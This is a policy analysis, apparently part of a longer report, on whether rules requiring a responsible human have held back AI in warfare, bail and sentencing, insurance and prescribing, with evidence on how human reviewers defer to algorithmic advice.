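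Anthropic, a private company, declined to take part in something the law allowed, much as an insurer might refuse to cover a risk. Its refusal was less effective as a barrier. OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and no weapon is known to have been delayed by the lack of Claude. Amodei's stated reason also mainly concerned reliability, so the dispute offers only limited support for the view that the lack of a responsible human holds these weapons back.

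### Weapons that select their own targets

The strongest evidence that machines have been allowed to choose targets comes from defensive systems. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has its own radar. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, though a sailor can order it to stop. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres in about 17 seconds, which leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. Navies accepted this decades before the debate about killer robots, because the targets are objects rather than people and the alternative is losing the ship.

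Israel's Harpy is a less well-known offensive weapon of the same generation. Its maker has sold it to several countries since the 1990s. It flies over an area, detects enemy radars by their signals and dives on one. The operator chooses the area but not the particular radar. Harpy would be autonomous under the American definition, though it searches only for a kind of signal that civilians rarely produce.

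The evidence from Libya is a few sentences in a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel wrote that in 2020, as forces of the Tripoli government pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted those troops down, and that these systems could attack without a data link to an operator. The Kargu-2's presence in Libya is documented, but the panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode during an attack or that one had killed anyone. News outlets took the report to mean that a robot had killed someone on its own for the first time. The head of the drone's Turkish maker said that an operator has to choose the target.

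In Gaza the dispute is about software that recommends people as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that checks had found it wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of work.

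The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Israel's use of software to help produce targets is well documented, because its own military has described such a system. The error rate and the 20 seconds rest on anonymous testimony. Neither side claims that the software launched attacks, and in both accounts a person approved them. If the officers' account is right, a human was responsible in name but the machine did most of the choosing, which fits experiments in which people defer to a machine's advice.

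Coalition armies have no shared standard for how much a person has to do in targeting decisions. American, British and NATO policies each word the requirement differently, according to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website.

In Ukraine, a pilot steers a small attack drone through a video link, which enemy jammers often cut in the last few hundred metres. Both sides have therefore fitted drones with software that locks onto the image of a target the pilot has picked and completes the attack alone. In a 2025 report, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS put the share of drones that hit their target at 10 to 20 percent under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with such software. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. Commanders are unlikely to give up that advantage over a philosophical doubt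 about responsibility, and this software raises little such doubt because the pilot has chosen the target.

Evidence that drones in Ukraine choose targets without a pilot is weaker. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its drones had carried out some attacks without human involvement, but it had a commercial interest in making that claim. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Its analysts had examined captured drones, from which they could learn what the software can do but not how often Russian troops let it choose targets.

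### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they agreed on a list of principles, including that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That principle addresses the responsibility gap, but none of the principles are legally binding.

The convention's members met again in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Nearly 100 states supported negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others wanted to finish a treaty within a year. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 states can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty to opposition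 from the United States and Russia.

Just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session, the members settled for less. They will spend two years drafting an international instrument that may contain no legal obligations and that they are to "elaborate by consensus", according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. That title calls the result a collapse, while The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) says it opened a path to an agreement. Both descriptions are fair, because the talks now have a task and a target date, 2028 according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the states that objected to a treaty can still veto the result.

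Supporters could leave the forum and write a treaty among themselves, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatize the weapons but would not bind the countries most likely to build them.

The United States is planning for far more drones. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new command needs authorisation from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. The word "Autonomous" in its name is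 little evidence that machines will choose the targets, since many of the drones it would bring together have remote pilots. But a pilot for every drone becomes expensive when there are thousands, which is the pressure that Adams predicted.

### Why liability hardly reaches a state at war

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a highly automated air defence system, but its captain decided to fire after the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat, and the judges held that the makers could not be liable either. Unlike a passenger in a car with defective brakes,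 the victim of a defective weapon in combat generally can't sue the manufacturer.

Iran also brought a case at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Such payments depend on negotiation between governments, and few victims have a government that can take a superpower to court. Victims can't easily sue in their own country's courts either, because the court ruled in 2012 that a state is immune in foreign courts even for grave crimes by its armed forces.

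Criminal law can punish individuals, but usually only for deliberate acts. The International Criminal Court can try citizens of countries that have not joined it, such as the United States, Russia and Israel, for crimes committed on a member's territory. But its statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless with an autonomous weapon would probably not be convicted.

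Having a human in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held criminally responsible. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew and commanders were all identifiable. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it found that none of them knew the building was a hospital. So part of the accountability gap that *Mind the Gap* blamed on robots comes from the law of war itself.

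Insurance doesn't restrain states either. Ordinary policies exclude war, and a government pays for its own losses.

Armies have other reasons for caution, most importantly that a weapon nobody controls can kill their own side. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. An advisory board to the Pentagon found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended more human control because of these losses, with no lawsuit involved. Military discipline, rules of engagement and fear of starting a wider war also make armies cautious. All these restraints weaken when an army is desperate or when jamming makes human control impossible.

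### The verdict on warfare

| Barrier | Verdict to December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon policy on human judgment and senior approval | Reshaped | Some weapons capable of full autonomy are in service with an operator selecting targets |
| An international treaty | No visible effect | No binding rules; drafting runs to 2028 |
| After-the-fact liability | No visible effect | Courts shield both the state and its suppliers |
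| Anthropic's refusal | No visible effect | The Pentagon had other suppliers |

The need for a responsible human has not kept machines from selecting objects such as missiles and radars as targets, because armed forces have used machines that do this for decades. The public evidence is too thin for a firm verdict on machines that select people. Armies have strong reasons to hide their use, and an attack by an autonomous drone can look the same from the ground as one by a piloted drone.

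As far as outsiders can tell, Work's promise has held except in missile defence. The United States has not confirmed using a weapon that picks out people by itself. But the software for recognising people in a battle was immature for most of that time, so the promise may not have constrained the Pentagon much. Adams was right about missile defence, where the need for speed had already taken decisions away from humans, and partly right about Ukraine, although jamming was a bigger factor there than speed or numbers. Guterres's deadline will almost certainly pass without a treaty, so Anderson and Waxman have been right so far about a ban. But Kunduz and the *Vincennes* give little support to their claim that the existing laws of war are enough without one.

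## When a human signature satisfies the rule: what reviewers do with a machine's advice

Article 22 of the GDPR, the Wisconsin ruling on risk scores and Detroit's rules on face recognition all let an organisation use a machine's output as long as a person makes the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government software. A reviewer who studies every case slows automation down and changes its results, but an organisation can often also comply by employing someone who signs whatever appears on the screen, which adds a salary to its costs and has little other effect.

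### Five checks on a reviewer

The time per case is the easiest thing to check. Reviewing a thousand files takes about 167 hours, roughly a month's work, at ten minutes each, but a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each. If nobody could read the file in the time allowed, the reviewer is relying on the machine. This was probably true of the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target.

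The second check is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the machine's recommendation. Green notes that European and British guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is fully automated in practice. But a rate near zero could also mean that the machine is nearly always right. An organisation can find out which is true by slipping in some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer corrects.

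The third check is whether overrides improve outcomes, since a high override rate doesn't show that they do. The fourth is whether the reviewer sees information that the machine lacks. If she has only the machine's inputs, she has to predict better from the same facts to improve on its advice, which is hard if her employer bought the machine because it predicts better than the staff.

The last thing to check is who gets blamed when a reviewer overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong. If one bad override could cost a caseworker her promotion, but nobody would criticise her for following bad advice, she has a strong reason to sign off on what the machine recommends.

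### A reviewer with 1,000 cases

Suppose a machine recommends yes or no in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. A reviewer overrides 150 of the recommendations. If her overrides are unrelated to the machine's errors, about 10 percent of them, or 15, will fall on wrong recommendations. She corrects those 15 errors, misses the other 85 and turns 135 right answers into wrong ones. That leaves 220 errors, more than twice as many as the machine would have made alone.

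In general, if the machine's error rate is e and the reviewer overrides a share r of the cases at random, the final error rate is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = e + r(1 − 2e)

This is higher than e whenever the machine is right more than half the time.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 150 | 15 | 135 | 220 |
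| Is right in half of her overrides | 150 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| Is right in 60 percent of her overrides | 150 | 90 | 60 | 70 |

She improves on the machine's advice only if more than half of her overrides are right, even though only one recommendation in ten is wrong. An annual report that gave only the override rate would show the same 15 percent for the last three reviewers.

The calculation treats wrongly jailing someone and wrongly releasing them as equally bad. If wrongly jailing someone is three times as bad, overrides that free people are worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of them are right.

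### Judges who often disagree

The best field evidence comes from American courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, a checklist rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up 90 percent of cases. To override it, a judge only had to give a court officer a reason over the phone, which could be as short as "flight risk".

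Albright compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom there was no recommendation, before and after the law changed. The recommendation and the other effects of the change raised the share of these defendants who didn't have to post money by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, so judges were still overriding the recommendation in roughly half of cases.

Figures published by the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, show a smaller effect on how many people left jail. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. One reason for the difference is that some defendants who must post bail can afford it, so they are released either way.

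Judges in Virginia departed from risk scores partly because they had other aims. In the early 2000s the state began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending alternatives to prison or jail for those with low scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just above and below the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of those who received it.

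Virginia's judges were especially lenient with young defendants, who had high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. If judges had fully followed the scores, young people's chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older people's, but it rose by 4. In the courts that responded most to the scores, judges were also more likely to be lenient with a white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same high score.

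Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time. But the judges' departures from the scores should not all be counted as mistakes, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Whether an override improves outcomes depends on which outcomes the reviewer is supposed to pursue.

Bail is a cleaner test because the law gives judges the narrower aim of releasing most people while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. But nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this by studying a large mid-Atlantic city that assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the people released by lenient judges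 helped show how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers could then estimate, for each judge, how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people.

The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the study. On average, their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides no better than random, like the second reviewer in the table.

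The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on relevant facts that the score left out, such as mental health and drug use. The weaker judges paid too much attention to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, so short hearings did not by themselves prevent good overrides.

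These percentages come from only 62 judges, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. The review also describes the first randomised field trial of a bail score, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it.

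### Experiments on people who defer

Laboratory studies had given a different impression. In experiments published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict misconduct by criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's score. *Man and machine* reports that people who saw the score predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The score also affected predictions about Black and white defendants differently. Green's later article adds that the participants struggled to judge how accurate the algorithm was and were usually wrong about when to depart from it.

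More recent experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue 560 times with advice from an AI system. In 67 of these assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times, so by this measure the experts would have done slightly better without the advice. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

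Those 38 harmful changes amount to about 7 percent of all assessments. That figure understates the danger of wrong advice, because the total includes assessments where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. They switched to follow wrong advice at rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent in the two samples. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

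### Why the findings seem to conflict

Judges in Kentucky rejected many machine recommendations, so people do not always defer blindly to machines. Some experiments have found such deference, known as automation bias, partly because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake or expertise in the tasks and earn more by finishing quickly. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

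Professional experience is not always enough, however. Green cites research on London police officers who judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges probably find it easier to disagree with a machine because they have the charges, the criminal record and firm habits of sentencing, while an officer who receives a match may know nothing else about the person.

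People can also follow too much bad advice and reject too much good advice. The judges Angelova and her colleagues studied overrode 18 percent of recommendations. Yet their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, so the advice did influence them. Judges and experimental participants differ in how often they disagree with a machine, but most seem poor at choosing when to disagree.

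### Who takes the blame

Albright suggests that judges in Kentucky became more lenient because the recommendation let them blame the legislature if a release went wrong. A judge who demands money from a harmless person rarely finds out that it was unnecessary, but everyone can see the mistake if a released defendant commits a crime. Judges already had the risk ratings before June 2011, so if the recommendations mattered only because they conveyed the ratings, adding them should have changed nothing.

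The new law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions near the cutoff by 30 to 40 percent.

Judges can also become harsher to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

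Fear of liability may also affect whether people consult a machine at all. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) draws on 16 interviews in medicine, law, journalism and public services, and lists legal, professional and political liability among the considerations in that decision.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a system's failure can fall on an operator who had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

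One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's designers had left out the gauge and its managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Prosecutors likewise charged the Uber safety driver after deciding not to charge the company.

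In Albright's case, Kentucky's legislature openly told judges what to do, so a judge who complied could share the blame with the legislature. In Elish's case, by contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island were there to deal with failures, so any failure looked like their fault. A law that tells reviewers to use their own judgement puts them in a position similar to the operators', because they may be blamed for following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

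### Green's objection and the reply

Green argues that oversight rules make government algorithms look legitimate without giving anyone real control over them. Lawmakers worry that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, so they require a person to review its output. The requirement reassures the public, and agencies adopt tools that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. But most reviewers can't reliably catch the tool's errors, and when something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewers. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams based on a facial recognition match, the police chief and the software's suppliers blamed the investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the software.

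An agency can also change how it describes a tool when critics object. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". Seven of Green's 41 documents require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court accepted the use of a risk score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it, even though a score has no use if it never changes a sentence.

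Green's remedy would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that human review works, and to win public approval.

The usual reply is that organisations can design review that works. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child-welfare staff who received erroneous risk scores, and Green accepts that they overrode many of them. He also thinks it is promising to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's.

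*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases with known errors, showing them how confident the system is, and making sure overriding it doesn't harm their careers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says designers should specify the task, its risks and the system's degree of autonomy. Its example is software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. A recruiter can check the score by watching the recording, but not if the software shows only the number.

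Another design sends people only the cases in which the machine's confidence is low. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this idea on 1,918 examples, using ratings from 475 people. Suppose that in the earlier example, 60 of the machine's 100 errors are among the 200 cases with the lowest confidence. A reviewer who sees only those cases has five times as long for each, and 30 percent of the recommendations she sees are wrong instead of 10 percent. But nobody reviews the cases that contain the other 40 errors.

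The court studies support Green's account of how review usually works, since most judges made decisions less accurate when they overrode the algorithm. The 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm show that better review is possible. Green also objects that some tools, such as police face recognition, would be unjust even if accurate, and no design for catching errors answers that objection.

### How to score a sign-off

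A scorer can ask what would happen if the organisation's reviewers simply approved everything the machine recommended. If nearly all the outcomes would be the same, the machine is making the decisions, and the scorer should count them as fully automated whatever the organisation calls them. The EU's top court reasoned similarly when it treated a SCHUFA credit score that lenders nearly always follow as a decision in itself. In such cases, the scorer should rate the barrier "no visible effect", or "reshaped" if the cost or delay of review changed how the organisation used the system.

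If many outcomes would change, people are still deciding. The verdict is "reshaped" if the organisation would have fully automated the decision without the rule. Kentucky doesn't meet that condition, because there is no sign that the state wanted software to set bail by itself.

| What the records show | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Seconds per case, hardly any overrides, planted errors missed | Deployment under another name |
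| Many overrides, unrelated to the machine's errors | The barrier kept people in charge but did not make decisions more accurate |
| Most overrides correct an error | The barrier kept people in charge and improved decisions |
| People review only the uncertain cases | Fully automated for the rest; apply the checks to the reviewed cases |
| No figures on time, overrides or outcomes | No verdict on human control |

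A forecast that "a human will stay in the loop" may combine two predictions, that people will keep the final say and that they will catch the machine's mistakes. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city kept the final say, but most of them didn't improve on the algorithm. If an organisation publishes no figures, its account of its reviewers is weak evidence for either prediction, because the organisation may need to describe their role as substantial to comply with the law.

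## Which barriers held, and what that implies for a new claim

Driving, lending, hiring, policing and warfare produced 24 verdicts. The table sorts them by kind of barrier.

| Kind of barrier | Blocked or delayed | Reshaped | No visible effect | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Blocked: driverless taxis in New York and Massachusetts, where governors dropped plans to allow them. Delayed: driverless taxis in California, which suspended Cruise | Autonomous weapons, some of which serve with an operator choosing targets | None | None |
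| Ban | Blocked: police face recognition in San Francisco. Delayed: the same in Virginia and New Orleans, which reversed their bans | None | Crime prediction in Santa Cruz, where police had already stopped; a weapons treaty, which states have not agreed | EU limits on live face recognition |
| Lawsuits | None | Face recognition in Detroit, after a wrongful arrest; in Britain, after *Bridges* | Driverless taxis, which drew few claims; private driverless cars, which may not be ready; hiring software, which employers kept using; crime prediction, which no court stopped; warfare, where states have immunity | Workday's liability as an agent; newer state rules on hiring |
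| Duty to explain or disclose | None | US loan refusals, for which lenders found ways to produce reasons; risk scores in sentencing, which now carry warnings | The GDPR, which left complex models legal; New York City's hiring audits, which few employers posted | EU duties for credit scoring |
| Refusal by an insurer or supplier | None | None | Driverless taxis, which insurers cover; Anthropic's terms, since the Pentagon had other suppliers | None |

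All four cases of blocking or delay involved a permit or a ban. Lawsuits and duties to explain sometimes changed how organisations used a system, but there is no clear case in which they kept one out of use.

### Why some barriers held

The simplest explanation is timing. A rule that requires permission keeps a system out of use until somebody grants it, while after-the-fact liability leaves the system in use until somebody sues. New York fits this explanation, because Waymo's cars stayed out once the governor withdrew her plan, and nobody had to prove any harm. Detroit and Santa Cruz fit it less well, because one lawsuit changed police practice in Detroit, while Santa Cruz's ban had no visible effect.

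New York also had organised taxi and rideshare drivers, who gained from the block. San Francisco's ban on face recognition lasted with support from campaigners, though nobody's income depended on it. California's drivers had as much to lose as New York's, but Waymo still expanded there. One difference is that New York's politicians had to approve a new law, while California's agencies were applying an existing permit system. A group can probably stop a new law more easily than it can stop an agency from granting a permit under an old one.

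A third explanation, that firms ignore liability if they can afford it, doesn't fit every case. It fits Waymo, which had billions of dollars from investors, and a state at war, which pays for its own losses. But General Motors could also have paid for Cruise's crash, and Cruise still had to take its driverless cars off the road in California because regulators had suspended its permit.

Liability also depends on whether the injured person can discover the machine's part in the decision. Rejected job applicants and criminal defendants often can't, which helps to explain why few of them sue. People hit by a driverless car can, yet driverless taxis still spread. A company whose cars rarely crash will face few claims, even if the harm is easy to trace.

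Finally, a rule may matter only if an authority enforces it. California suspended Cruise within weeks, while New York City's officials missed most of the potential hiring-law violations that state auditors found. But even strict enforcement won't keep out AI that the rule allows. Complex credit models remained legal after the EU's top court strengthened the right to an explanation.

Timing and enforcement together fit the most cases. Organised groups seem to matter mainly because they give politicians a reason to keep an existing barrier.

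### What the verdicts cannot prove

Excluding the four untested barriers, seven verdicts concern permits and bans and 13 concern other barriers. If chance alone had decided which four of the 20 verdicts were "blocked" or "delayed", all four would have concerned permits or bans in 35 of 4,845 possible arrangements, or 0.7 percent.

That isn't strong evidence, because the four cases aren't independent. They involve only two technologies, driverless taxis and face recognition, and Waymo supplies most of the evidence on taxis. The count also depends on how the cases are grouped. Here, New York and Massachusetts share one verdict, and Virginia and New Orleans share another.

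The effect of a ban may also be hard to separate from the effect of public distrust, because politicians tend to ban what voters already distrust, and distrust could slow a technology even without a ban. The effect of liability is harder to see than that of a ban, because a carmaker that drops a driverless model for fear of lawsuits may leave no public record. The scorer would then wrongly write "no visible effect". All five fields attracted well-known predictions, so they may not represent fields that few people wrote about.

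### Telling a legal delay from a technical one

The best test compares how the same product fared in similar places with different rules. Waymo carried passengers in ten American cities but had no service in New York or Boston, and the law is a likely reason. Boston's snow is another possible reason, so a northern city that allowed driverless taxis would be a better comparison for it than Phoenix.

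A scorer can also look at what firms did in the month a rule changed. Cruise stopped running driverless cars in California as soon as the state suspended its permits, so the permit requirement was a real barrier. Upstart kept automating loans after it gave up its no-action letter in June 2022, so it probably didn't need the letter to do so.

Use may be growing anyway, and combining the two comparisons helps account for that. Suppose a company makes 1,000 automated decisions a month in each of two states. One state drops its requirement for human sign-off, and three months later the company makes 5,000 a month there and 1,500 in the other state. Growth in the second state suggests that 500 of the first state's 4,000 extra decisions would have come without the change, so the estimated effect of dropping the requirement is 3,500 decisions a month. That estimate would be too high if the company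 had moved staff or advertising from the second state to the first, because this would have slowed growth in the second state.

Before making either comparison, the scorer should ask whether the system worked at all. If nobody uses a system even where it is legal, the law is probably not the main obstacle. This is why the law was a poor explanation for the slow first decade of driverless cars.

### What insurers now do about AI

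Insurers covered driverless taxis, but since 2025 some have excluded AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes model policy wordings that insurers widely treat as the industry standard. In January 2026 it released optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. A lawyer told Carrier Management in July that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions.

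Some insurers go further. *The AI Coverage Gap*, a briefing by the law firm Lathrop GPM, describes "absolute" exclusions that remove all cover if a claim involves the use or development of AI.

New cover for AI exists too, but exclusions are more common, according to the law firm Fenwick. It compares AI with hacking. Older policies often covered hacking without mentioning it, but insurers later excluded it and sold separate cover. If AI follows the same path, the exclusions will do more to raise the price of using it than to prevent its use.

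The ISO exclusions also don't apply to most of the decisions in the five fields. A wrongly refused loan or job application usually causes none of the listed injuries, and cars and doctors are insured under separate policies. Malpractice insurers have been slower to exclude AI. In October 2025 the chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim. She said some other insurers were adding special terms or separate cover for practices that rely heavily on AI.

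An AI system can still be worth using after a company loses insurance for it. Suppose a chatbot saves a company $200,000 a year and has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing an injury that costs $20 million. The average loss is $40,000 a year, so a company that could pay $20 million would probably keep the chatbot even without insurance. A company worth $5 million might keep it too, because its owners can't normally lose more than the company is worth. An insurance exclusion is more likely to stop a deployment when a law or a customer requires insurance.

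Insurance exclusions and new cover have so far had no visible effect on whether companies use AI. There is no well-documented case of a company abandoning an AI system because an insurer excluded it, or of new cover deciding a launch. It is still early, since most companies have renewed their policies only once since January. A lawyer quoted by Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers will use the exclusions.

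### The old argument in its present form

In the 2010s, the argument was that organisations would keep serious decisions away from machines because somebody had to answer for those decisions. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that organisations are giving control away "one delegation at a time" until nobody is in a position to refuse. In their view, an organisation controls a system only if someone there can notice that something has gone badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo its effects. That person must also stand to lose something by doing nothing.

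One proposal is to make a named person responsible for every consequential decision, give a supervisor the power to stop the system, and publish figures on how long AI takes to build and how long it takes to check. Its proponents studied 50 older safeguards and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to start small, but the study included only rules that grew into safeguards, so it can't show how many didn't.

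Most of this is advice, so deployment figures can't show whether it is right. But it includes the factual claim that organisations don't reliably keep a responsible person in place on their own. Hiring supports that claim, since Workday says employers made the decisions and employers can point to Workday's grades. Lending is a partial counterexample, because the law holds the lender responsible for every refusal, whether a person or software made it.

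A named person can also take the blame for a system they didn't control, as Elish warned. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by having someone challenge each decision in advance, and by judging it on what people knew at the time. They warn that judging by results alone would encourage people to avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

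In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new AI ability passes through several slow stages before it changes the economy. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Safety concerns, laws and social norms slow the last stages further. In slides on the essay, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Two of their examples, given in Prospect, are hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

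Critics tend to accept part of this. *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to play down its impact. Narayanan and Kapoor answer another critic, Thompson, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They say many readers find their framework useful for economic effects but are not convinced by their views on safety.

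The forecast is hard to score. Its timeframe of "decades" can't end before 2045, and the essay lists so many causes of delay that slow adoption would fit the forecast even if the law had no effect. The five fields give it mixed support. Driverless cars remain a tiny share of American cars, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In lending, however, Upstart made its first loans in 2014 and was automating more than 90 percent of its loans by 2026. Regulation slowed adoption mainly where an authority had to give permission first.

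### AI that prescribes medicine

In the United States, state and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe, so an AI system that prescribes without a doctor needs an exception. Someone who believes that a person must always be responsible for a prescription might predict that no such system will get an exception. A checkable version is: "Until the end of 2028, no AI system in the United States will send prescriptions to pharmacies without a clinician approving each one first, except in temporary trials." If that comes true, the verdict on this barrier will be "blocked".

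The main test is in Utah, where the state's AI office and licensing division signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. Since January 2026, Doctronic has handled renewals of about 190 common drugs for Utah residents. The chatbot checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

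The state planned three phases, which would take the doctor out of the decision step by step.

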